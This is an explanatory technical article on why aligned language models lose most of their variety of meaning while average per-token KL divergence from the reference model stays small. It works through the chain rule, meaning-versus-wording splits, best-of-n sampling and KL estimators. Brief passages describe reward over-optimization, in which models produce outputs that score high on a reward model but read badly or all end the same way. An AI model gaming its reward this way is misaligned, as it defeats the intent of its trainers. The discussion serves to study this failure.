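# Why aligned language models can lose most of their variety of meaning while per-token KL divergence stays small

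## The two measurements and the apparent conflict between them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train a base model on a very large collection of writing (pretraining). They then train it further to follow instructions, please human raters or reach correct answers, and the result is called an aligned model. Aligned models are more useful than base models, but their responses are usually less varied. For example, a hundred requests for the same story tend to produce only a handful of plots. Yet at most places in a text, the aligned model's next-word probabilities are often close to the base model's. Researchers measure variety by comparing what responses mean, and they measure how closely the probabilities agree with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At first sight, the two measurements contradict each other.

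### How a model writes, and how training changes it

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and any text that already follows it (together, the prefix). A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix before it (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). The sampling program also has a temperature setting. At temperature 1 it uses the probabilities unchanged, lower values favor the most likely tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even.

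Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on example responses written by people or other models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 this way on demonstrations from about 40 contractors, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give each response a single score, higher for responses a labeler would prefer. Finally, the language model produced responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raised the probability of high-scoring responses. Labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this process to that of the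 original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on a fixed set of response pairs, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards (RLVR) still samples responses from the model but replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. Developers often run several of these methods in sequence. Olmo 3 Think, one of the open models examined in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts.

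### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution leaves the outcome. For a distribution p it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Suppose a story can open at sea or in a forest, and a model gives each opening a probability of one half. The entropy is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.9 for the sea and 0.1 for the forest, the entropy drops to 0.33 nats. The exponential of an entropy is an effective number of options, which here goes from 2 to about 1.4.

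KL divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln (p(x) / q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the trained model's 0.9 and 0.1 as p and the original model's 0.5 and 0.5 as q, it is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats. Swapping p and q gives 0.51 nats. If the trained model dropped the forest altogether, the first figure would rise only to 0.69, while the second would be infinite. The first calculation averages over the trained model's outputs and is called the reverse KL. The second averages over the original model's outputs and is called the forward KL. RLHF uses the reverse KL, so the penalty for abandoning an option completely is finite.

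The divergence is measured from a reference model, which in RLHF is usually the SFT model. Research comparisons often use the base model instead.

Both quantities can be computed for a single next-token distribution or for whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses (the sequence-level KL) therefore equals the sum of the divergences at each token position, averaged over the responses that the trained model generates. Per-token KL is the divergence at one position, and papers usually report it as an average over many positions.

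### Why RLHF penalizes divergence

A language model that maximizes average reward with no other constraint puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this holds even for a reward that captures human preferences perfectly.

The remedy is older than RLHF for large models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, tuned small networks to compose melodies and to propose drug-like molecules. Their rewards, such as rules of music theory, covered only part of what makes a melody good. So they kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and charged the tuned network for diverging from it, in order to retain both what it had learned from data and the diversity of its samples. Ziegler and colleagues applied the same penalty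 to GPT-2 with rewards learned from human judgments. In its standard form, RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ ρ),

where the average runs over prompts and over π's own responses, ρ is the reference model, and β sets the price of one nat of divergence.

The KL penalty has several purposes. Some of the raters for Ziegler and colleagues judged only the style of a passage, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. It also keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Further from that text, the reward model's scores become unreliable, and training can produce responses that score high but read badly. Ouyang and colleagues added a per-token penalty against the SFT model to limit this. The penalty also rewards entropy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*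 that it deters the model from "collapsing to a single mode".

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the SFT model as the common reference, and it estimates the KL penalty at each token as β times the difference between the trained model's and the reference model's log-probabilities for the sampled token. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a project on turning questions into database queries, reports one training run without the penalty (β at zero) in which entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. A small penalty early in training slowed the fall.

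Korbak and colleagues also gave the objective a second interpretation. Its exact optimum is

π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On their view it explains why penalized models keep the fluency and diversity of the original.

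The formula supports a weaker claim about diversity, which is that the amount of variety that survives depends on how sharply the reward separates the responses. Two responses with equal reward keep their old ratio of probabilities. But if one response's reward is higher by d, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by exp(d/β). With β at 0.1, a lead of half a point multiplies the odds by about 148. A practical objection is that, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches some threshold. Korbak and colleagues also conceded that their account does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

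DPO uses the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives β times the log-ratio of π to ρ, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. If human choices depend only on the difference in reward, as the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences assumes, then training on preference pairs aims at the same penalized optimum, as *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

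### The early discussion of mode collapse

Researchers borrowed the term mode collapse from work on image generators, where it means that a network produces only a few kinds of picture. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture, is an early account of it in language models. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with the instruction-following text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer, and it gave many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99 percent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci's choices were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the output became incoherent before any new answers appeared. When the author rewrote part of a response by hand,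 the continuation usually accommodated the change and then drifted back to the same conclusion. The post also reproduced summaries from a model that OpenAI had deliberately over-optimized against its reward model. They all followed one template, including the misspelling "postponees".

The post originally blamed RLHF, but its author added a correction at the top after learning that text-davinci-002 had probably not gone through RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 reply also from Conjecture, tested text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, and found that the fixation on 97 was gone. The reply argued that a KL penalty should keep a model's entropy near that of its reference, since a small divergence bounds the difference in entropy, but it allowed that the constants might be too large for the bound to be useful. It later acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4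 report showed a case of lower entropy after RLHF.

A commenter on the reply objected that total token entropy could be misleading, citing an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, that the original post had retold. OpenAI staff had accidentally over-trained a GPT model to write positive text, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model may have many ways of getting to the party, so its token entropy could look ordinary even though every story ends the same way. The commenter suggested measuring longer stretches of text, or distances between embeddings, which are vectors meant to be close together for texts with similar content. The reply's author had already tried embeddings and given up, because similar completions had embeddings that were far apart.

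The wedding party example is more useful than the "bugs" example for understanding the apparent conflict, although it comes without measurements. In the "bugs" example, the narrowing is visible in the token probabilities, so there is no conflict to explain.

### Sixty-four plots

Semantic diversity is the spread of a model's responses over meaning classes, or over a space of embeddings. For a story prompt, the responses that tell the same plot form one meaning class. For a mathematics problem, the classes might be final answers or strategies for reaching them. The reference model might have 64 equally likely plots for a 500-token story, each with an enormous number of possible wordings. Its entropy over plots would then be ln 64, or 4.16 nats, and its effective number of plots would be 64.

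If training moves all the probability onto one plot and leaves the wording within that plot unchanged, the effective number of plots falls from 64 to 1, while the divergence from the reference model averages only about 0.008 nats per token. Someone who reads a single story will notice nothing wrong, because the loss of variety is visible only across many outputs. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives this as one reason why the problem persists.

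Both halves of this pattern have been measured in real models, but the two results below come from different models with different training, so they do not show both effects in one model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a base model with its RLVR version on mathematics. Using a bounded measure related to KL, it found divergence near zero at more than 83 percent of token positions after one kind of RLVR. Karouzos and colleagues studied fiction and found that the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in aligned versions of Olmo 3. Those versions had also gone through SFT and DPO, and *Sparse but Critical* reports that SFT changes far more positions than RLVR does. Olmo models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety.

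Whether two models count as close also depends on whether KL divergence is averaged or summed over tokens, and on which reference model is used. The mean over 500 tokens can be tiny even if a few positions have changed completely, and the total for the response can still be large enough to allow the loss of most of the plots. Suppose that SFT cuts the 64 plots to 8 and RLHF then cuts those to 4, with the remaining plots equally likely at each stage. The final model has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the SFT model and 2.77 nats from the base model. A penalty against the SFT model applies only to the smaller figure, and it does not restore the 56 plots lost before RLHF began.

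## How a small per-token average can accompany complete collapse

Telling the same plot every time adds a fixed amount to the KL divergence. That amount depends on how likely the plot was under the reference model, not on the story's length. Averaging over tokens divides it by the number of tokens in the text.

### The chain rule

With y_t for token number t of a response y and y_<t for the tokens in front of it, the log-ratio between the trained model π and the reference model ρ is a sum over tokens:

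ln [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] = Σ_t ln [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / ρ(y_t | x, y_<t)].

The sequence-level KL is the average of the left-hand side over responses sampled from π. The right-hand side can be averaged one position at a time, as in the proof given in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026). The term for position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so everything after it drops out. Hold the prefix fixed and average over the token that π draws next. What comes out is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that prefix. Adding up the positions gives the chain rule:

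KL(π ‖ ρ) = E_{y ∼ π} [ Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ ρ(· | x, y_<t) ) ].

The chain rule is exact even when tokens depend on one another, because each term is conditional on all earlier tokens. It also holds when responses differ in length, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) notes, provided that the sum includes the marker that ends a text. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, treat this marker as one more symbol that the model can choose at every step. Without it, the sum would only partly capture a change in response length.

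The average per-token KL is the total divided by the expected number of tokens.

### Splitting the total into meaning and wording

The chain rule cuts a response up by position. The same algebra can cut it up by content. Sort all possible responses into meaning classes, so that every response belongs to exactly one class m. A model's probability for a response is then the probability of its class times the probability of that particular wording within the class. Taking logarithms and averaging as before gives

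KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ_m π(m) ln [π(m) / ρ(m)] + Σ_m π(m) KL( π(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m) ).

The first sum is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over classes. The second is the divergence in wording within each class, averaged over the classes that the trained model produces.

Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, use this split for software agents. An agent can issue the same database query as a JSON object or as a function call, so many different outputs carry out one action. They conclude that if the reward depends only on the action, the best model under the KL penalty keeps the reference model's wording within each action, because changing the wording would add to the penalty without raising the reward. The same reasoning applies to stories. If the reward depended only on plot, all of the KL divergence in the ideal result of RLHF would come from changes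 to the plots. A reader comparing two stories with the same plot, one from each model, could not tell from the prose which model wrote which.

Neither sum can be negative, so the divergence over classes can never exceed the total. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) states for any randomized map applied in the same way to both distributions. The inequality therefore holds even if the human reader or language model sorting stories into plots labels the same story differently on different days, as long as the labeler does not know which model wrote the story.

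### What it costs to keep one plot

Suppose the trained model writes only stories in class m and leaves the wording within that class as it was. The wording term is zero, and the class term has a single entry with π(m) = 1. The total is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = −ln ρ(m).

A model that writes only class m cannot have a smaller divergence, because changing the wording could only add to it. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression for a sampling procedure they call rewind-and-repeat. A program keeps drawing responses from the reference model until one reaches a set score. If a fraction w of the reference model's responses would reach that score, the procedure's KL divergence from the reference model is exactly ln(1/w), and it takes 1/w attempts on average.

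With 64 equally likely plots, ρ(m) is 1/64, so complete collapse onto one plot gives a KL divergence of ln 64, or 4.16 nats. Over 500 tokens, that is 0.0083 nats per token, the average quoted earlier.

The divergence could be concentrated in a few tokens. Suppose six words in a 500-token story settle the plot, each a choice between two options to which the reference model gives equal probability, such as sea or forest and winter or summer. These choices make 64 possible plots, but a collapsed model always generates the same one. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at each of those six positions and zero at the other 494. It is zero there even though 63 plots are gone, because the chain rule compares the two models after the same prefix, which the trained model generated. Once that prefix includes "sea", the reference model also continues with a story about the sea. The trained model's samples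 contain no forest stories, so the loss of those stories adds nothing to the divergence at later positions.

The divergence could also be spread across all 500 positions, with the model leaning slightly toward its plot at each one. A divergence of 0.0083 nats moves an even choice between two words to roughly 56 against 44, which looks harmless at any single position.

A model need not collapse completely to lose most of its variety. Suppose it puts 90 percent of its probability on one plot and spreads the rest evenly over the other 63. The divergence over plots is

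0.9 ln(0.9 × 64) + 0.1 ln(0.1 × 64/63) = 3.42 nats,

and the effective number of plots is about 2.1. When the reference model's plots are equally likely, the effective number that remains is always 64 · exp(−KL), with the KL divergence taken over plots. Each further nat divides it by e, about 2.7. The table gives the totals and averages for four degrees of narrowing, assuming that the wording within each plot stays the same.

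| What the trained model does with the 64 plots | Effective number of plots | Total KL (nats) | Per token, 100 tokens | Per token, 500 tokens | Per token, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 32, equally likely | 32 | 0.69 | 0.0069 | 0.0014 | 0.0003 |
| Keeps 8, equally likely | 8 | 2.08 | 0.0208 | 0.0042 | 0.0010 |
| Puts 90 percent on one | 2.1 | 3.42 | 0.0342 | 0.0068 | 0.0017 |
| Keeps 1 | 1 | 4.16 | 0.0416 | 0.0083 | 0.0021 |

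The even spread over 64 plots is a simplification, and real reference models probably make some plots more likely than others. Collapse onto a likely plot produces a smaller KL divergence. If one plot had half the probability and the other 63 split the rest evenly, the effective number of plots would be about 16. Collapse onto the most likely plot would then give a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats, or 0.0014 per token over 500 tokens, while collapse onto one of the rare plots would give 4.84 nats.

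Real plots also overlap, whereas the derivation puts every story in exactly one class. *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (2025), a mathematical study of a method for approximating complicated distributions, includes a result that allows for overlap. Its reference distribution is a mixture, which first picks a component and then draws an outcome from it, and different components can produce the same outcome. The KL divergence of a single component from the whole mixture is at most −ln w, where w is the component's share, so overlap can only lower the divergence.

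For mathematics, we have a rough count of the classes. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro list the distinct solution methods for 1,000 problems from the MATH benchmark. As a deliberately low estimate, they took the smallest number it gave for any problem, which was four. Collapse from m equally likely methods to one removes ln m nats of entropy. With four methods that is 1.39 nats, or 0.0014 per token in a solution of 1,000 tokens. Huang, Xu and Li also argue that RLVR tends to cause this kind of collapse. They prove that, for small learning rates and under several other assumptions, common RLVR algorithms push nearly all the probability for a problem onto one strategy. They define a strategy as a group of solutions whose probabilities rise and fall together during training. On one set of problems, these groups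 matched methods that a person would recognize.

### How length dilutes the average

In the table, complete collapse adds 0.042 nats per token in a 100-token anecdote and 0.002 in a 2,000-token story. The loss of plots is the same, but it is averaged over more tokens in the story. Anyone who compares two models by average per-token KL will judge the collapse in the story to be twenty times milder.

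This assumes that the number of plots stays the same as the text grows, which is not obviously true, because a longer story has room for more turns. If the story had a new choice among 64 equally likely continuations every 500 tokens, a 2,000-token story would have 64⁴ possible plots, about 17 million, and collapse onto one of them would produce a total KL divergence of 16.6 nats. The average would then stay at 0.0083 nats per token however long the story ran. That is still small, because the number of plots grows exponentially with length, while the KL divergence from losing all but one grows only in proportion to length.

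If the average KL per token stays fixed, the total grows with the length of the text. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 4.16 nats after about 4,160 tokens, a length that reasoning models often exceed. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) makes a similar point about entropy. Entropy losses add up over positions, and because the effective number of texts is the exponential of the entropy, each loss multiplies that number by a factor below one. A loss of 0.0083 nats at each of 500 positions leaves about one sixty-fourth of the effective number of texts. However, this measure counts texts rather than plots, and every plot could survive if the loss affected only wording.

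Guarantees based on the per-token average weaken with length for the same reason. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two independent responses to a prompt match, or by their average similarity. It proves that this figure differs between a target distribution and a model by at most the square root of the sequence-level KL from the target to the model. The sequence-level KL is the per-token average times the length, so for a fixed average the bound grows with the square root of the length. Once the sequence-level KL passes one nat, the bound allows any change in the figure. At 0.0083 nats per token, that happens after about 120 tokens.

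*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound of the same form on how much a model's performance on an earlier task can change. For a score between 0 and 1, the change is at most the square root of half the product of the length and the average per-token KL. With 500 tokens at an average of 0.0083 nats, the bound is 1.44, which doesn't rule out any change because the score can't change by more than 1.

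These are worst cases, and actual changes are usually smaller, so a small average allows collapse but doesn't make it likely. Skobelev and colleagues checked a related bound on single next-token distributions, using 100 small transformers and 150,000 contexts. The median change in the matching probability was 14 percent of what the bound allowed, but in one context it reached 98 percent.

### Best-of-n sampling

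The collapsed storyteller is an invention, but there is a procedure in everyday use whose divergence researchers can calculate. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n responses from the reference model, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this leaves the model itself unchanged. It does change the distribution of the responses that users receive, so one can still measure how far that distribution is from the reference. The usual formula is

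KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

When the reference model's responses are ranked by score, each has a place u in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the new distribution to the old one. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio under the new distribution, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

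At n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats, or 0.0037 per token over 500 tokens. Best-of-16 returns a response outside the reward model's top 10 percent only if all sixteen draws fall outside it, which has probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 percent. The share of responses from the top 10 percent therefore rises from 10 percent to about 81 percent. If those top responses are all one kind of story, about four out of five users will get that kind.

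In the split into meaning and wording, 1.42 of the 1.84 nats come from moving the class from 10 to 81 percent. The other 0.42 come from best-of-16 favoring higher scores within the class and within the rest. Rewind-and-repeat with its threshold at the same top tenth would return only outputs from that tenth, at a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

The KL divergence doesn't depend on which qualities the reward model scores highly, so it can't show whether the plots have changed or only the wording. If the scores reflect only style, and every plot has the same spread of good and bad style, best-of-16 returns each plot exactly as often as the reference model does. The KL divergence is still 1.84 nats, all of it from changes in wording.

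#### When the formula is only an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues and several later papers treated the formula as an exact value. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same. The calculation above assumes that u can take any value between 0 and 1, which is nearly true when each response is very improbable. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Any single 500-token story should have a probability well below one in a million. With δ at one in a million and n = 16, the error is less than 0.0005 nats.

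When answers are short, the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence can overstate how far it is from the reference model. In the simplest example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs, one with a higher reward. However large n becomes, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the higher-reward output is always given. The formula grows without limit and already gives 1.84 nats at n = 16. Beirami and colleagues found the same overestimate with Google's Gemma 9B on prompts that leave little room for variation, such as a question about the capital of France.

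*Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) derives a tight limit on how far best-of-n can move any bounded measure of a model's output, and compares it with limits based on KL divergence. If a class consists of the highest-scoring fraction p of responses, best-of-n raises its share from p to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At n = 16, the increase is largest when p is about 17 percent. The share then rises by 78 percentage points, to about 95 percent. Pinsker's inequality, the best-known limit based on KL, would allow an increase of 96 points.

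### What a small total rules out

Pinsker's inequality says how far the probability of any class can move when all one knows is the total KL divergence. *ThinkSafe* (2026) derives it from the split into meaning and wording with just two classes, some set of responses and everything else. Let the set have probability b under the reference model and a under the trained model. Dropping the wording terms, which cannot be negative, leaves

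KL(π ‖ ρ) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

A little calculus shows that the right-hand side is at least 2(a − b)², so

|a − b| ≤ √(KL/2).

If the total KL divergence is 0.02 nats, no class of responses can gain or lose more than 10 percentage points of probability, however the responses are sorted into classes. A class that starts at 50 percent can come close to this limit, since moving it to 60 percent requires 0.0201 nats.

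A total KL divergence of 0.02 nats limits the loss of variety even more tightly for the 64 plots. If all of it came from favoring a single plot, that plot's probability would rise from 1.6 percent to about 4.6 percent. The effective number of plots could not fall below 64 · exp(−0.02), or 62.7. A small total therefore does preserve variety here, and the apparent conflict comes from averaging over tokens. The collapsed storyteller's total is 4.16 nats, about 200 times larger than 0.02, but averaged over 500 tokens it is only about 0.008 nats per token. To keep the total for a 500-token story within 0.02 nats, the average could be at most 0.00004 nats per token.

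Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit once the total KL reaches 2 nats, because it then allows a probability to move by 100 percentage points. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces the right-hand side with √(1 − exp(−KL)), which always stays below 100 points. At 4.16 nats it allows a move of 99.2 points, and the favored plot gains 98.4 points in the collapse.

A model can lose its rare plots even when the total KL divergence is tiny. Pinsker's inequality limits how many percentage points the probability of a class can change, and a rare class has few points to lose. Removing a set of plots that together hold 1 percent of the probability, while keeping the proportions among the rest the same, gives a KL divergence of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, whether the set contains one unusual plot or ten thousand. If the set is small, the effective number of plots may hardly change, but someone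 who samples many thousands of stories to find the unusual ones would notice the loss.

### Divergence from wording alone

The total KL divergence can be large even when no meaning has been lost. Suppose the reference model writes "do not" and "don't" equally often, and a typical story has 20 places where either would fit. A model trained on informal prose might always write "don't" and change nothing else. Each place adds 0.69 nats, so the total is 13.9 nats, or 0.028 per token over 500 tokens. That is more than three times the divergence from losing 63 of the 64 plots, even though the model still produces every plot as often as before.

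Conversely, a small divergence over grouped outcomes can accompany a large divergence between the full distributions. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model on a grouped divergence, warns of this. For example, two models can match in how often they tell each plot but differ greatly in how they tell it.

The total divergence measured in one experiment was large enough to allow this kind of collapse. Amini and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on movie reviews and used DPO to make its reviews positive. They gave the resulting model 512 short openings and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. The divergence from the reference model averaged 6.76 nats per continuation, which is enough for the model to collapse onto one of about 860 kinds of review that were equally likely under the reference model. If half the reference model's continuations were already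 positive, making all of them positive would require only 0.69 nats. The other six nats could have come from repeating a few opinions about a few kinds of film, or from using certain adjectives more often. Finding out which would require sorting the reviews by content and comparing how often each kind appears under the two models.

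## What a reported KL figure leaves out

Papers and training logs often give a single number labeled "KL". To interpret it, a reader needs to know the direction of the divergence, the averaging method, the estimator, and the reference model. Each of these choices can make a loss of variety hard to see.

### Direction

The reverse KL averages over the trained model's stories, which rarely include a plot that the model has almost stopped producing. In the earlier example with 90 percent of the probability on one plot, that plot contributes 3.65 nats and the other 63 together contribute −0.23, for a reverse KL of 3.42 nats. The second contribution is negative because the log-ratio is negative for any plot that has become rarer.

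The forward KL averages over the reference model's stories, and 63 of every 64 have one of the neglected plots:

(1/64) ln[(1/64) / 0.9] + (63/64) ln[(1/64) / (0.1/63)] = 2.19 nats.

Here the forward KL is the smaller of the two, but the order changes as the collapse goes further.

| Probability of the favored plot | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Effective number of plots |
|---|---|---|---|
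| 90% | 3.42 | 2.19 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 4.06 | 4.45 | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 4.15 | 6.72 | 1.01 |
| 99.9999% | 4.16 | 13.52 | 1.00 |

The reverse KL cannot exceed ln 64, or 4.16 nats. The forward KL has no upper limit and grows by about 2.3 nats each time the neglected plots become ten times rarer. The reverse KL is nearly the same for the 99.9 percent model and the model in the last row, although a thousand stories sampled from the 99.9 percent model should include about one with a different plot, and a thousand from the other would almost certainly include none.

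The forward KL can also exaggerate a small loss, because it is infinite if a model drops even one rare plot completely. In practice it is usually finite, since language models give every token some probability, but sampling that cuts off unlikely tokens can make it infinite.

Some research reports the forward KL instead. *RL's Razor*, cited in *Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course, found that the forward KL on a new task predicts how much a model forgets of older tasks (R² = 0.96). That forward KL is not comparable with the reverse KL in an RLHF log.

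### Sums and means

Recall the collapsed 500-token story in which six words settle the plot, with a divergence of ln 2 at each. Suppose that it shares a training batch with three mathematics solutions of 2,500 tokens each, on which the trained and reference models agree exactly. The same six words can then produce any of these figures:

| Reported figure | Calculation | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the story | 6 × ln 2 | 4.16 |
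| Mean over the story's tokens | 4.16 / 500 | 0.0083 |
| Mean of the four responses' sums | 4.16 / 4 | 1.04 |
| Mean of the four responses' per-token means | 0.0083 / 4 | 0.0021 |
| Mean over all tokens in the batch | 4.16 / 8,000 | 0.0005 |

Training programs differ in how they combine per-token KL values. Lambert's sample code sums them over the response, as does the penalty described in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a standard RLHF algorithm in its open-source library TRL. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* covers Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The original GRPO averaged over each response's tokens and then over responses. Hugging Face's default now averages over all the tokens in the batch together, and *KDRL* (2025), which combines RL with training on a teacher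 model, does the same within a group of responses. Pooling tokens this way gives long responses more weight, so a collapsed story has little effect on the KL figure when it is pooled with long solutions.

A logged metric's label can also be misleading. The PPO documentation describes one metric as "mean token-level entropy", but the formula beside it sums over the tokens in each response, so the metric grows with response length.

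A mean can also hide a few large values. The training library twinkle-kit therefore logs the largest divergence at any single token alongside the mean. Its documentation gives an example with a maximum of 0.15 and a mean of 0.003, measured between two successive versions of a model during training. For the collapsed story, the maximum would be 0.69 and the mean 0.0083, so the maximum would reveal the large divergence at the six words. If the same total divergence were spread evenly over all 500 positions, both figures would be 0.0083.

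### Estimates from samples

An exact sequence-level KL requires a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described three estimators that are now standard. Each uses responses from the trained model π and the ratio r = ρ/π of the two models' probabilities for the sampled token:

k1 = −ln r

k2 = (ln r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

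The first estimator is the plain log-ratio. Its average is exactly the reverse KL, but individual values can be negative and vary widely. The second is never negative, but its average differs slightly from the reverse KL. The third adds r − 1 to the first. This term averages to zero over the trained model's samples, so it leaves the average unchanged and tends to cancel much of the noise.

Schulman tested the estimators k1, k2 and k3 on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 but only 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. When the true divergence was 0.5 nats, the average k2 estimate was off by 25 percent, and k3 was still slightly less noisy than k1.

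Schulman's bell curves differ slightly everywhere, whereas a collapsed story-writing model may differ greatly from its reference model at a few words. Suppose the reference model chooses between "sea" and "forest" with equal probability, and the trained model chooses "sea" 99.9 percent of the time. The true divergence at that word is 0.685 nats.

| Estimator | When the model writes "sea" (999 times in 1,000) | When it writes "forest" (once in 1,000) | Average |
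|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.692 | −6.21 | 0.685 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 19.3 | 0.259 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 493 | 0.685 |
| Exact sum over the vocabulary | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

GRPO usually estimates KL with k3. At words like this one, k3 nearly always gives 0.19, less than a third of the true divergence, and very rarely gives a value so large that a researcher might take it for a bug. Its average is accurate only over many thousands of samples. The k1 estimator works better here because it is nearly right on almost every sample. The k2 estimator is biased, so taking more samples doesn't correct its error.

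If the trained model never writes "forest", k3 is wrong even on average. Its extra term averages zero only if the reference model gives no probability to text that the trained model cannot produce, as Amini and colleagues note in a footnote. When collapse breaks this condition, the average estimate is too low by exactly the probability that the reference model gave to the lost options. That probability is 0.5 at each of the six words, so the estimated total for the collapsed story is 1.16 nats instead of 4.16.

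Amini and colleagues propose an estimator based on the idea in the last row of the table. They still sample a response from the trained model, but at each position they replace the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. This step, called Rao–Blackwellization, keeps the average correct, never increases the variance, and never gives a negative figure. It adds little computation because the models have already computed a probability for every token.

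They compared the estimators on their GPT-2 model for positive movie reviews. With one sample per prompt, the plain log-ratio gave a mean of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator gave the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.11, or about half the variance. With ten samples, the standard deviations fell to 0.05 and 0.03. Applied to whole responses, k3 gave a mean of 6.28 nats with either one or ten samples, and its standard deviation with one sample was 2.54. They attribute the error in the mean to numerical instability in computing r. The trained model occasionally wrote a negative review that had been likely under the reference model, which made r enormous. Scaling the extra term by a coefficient fitted to 1,000 samples fixed this, but the result was no more precise than the plain log-ratio. Training libraries usually apply k3 to one token at a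 time, which makes the ratios less extreme.

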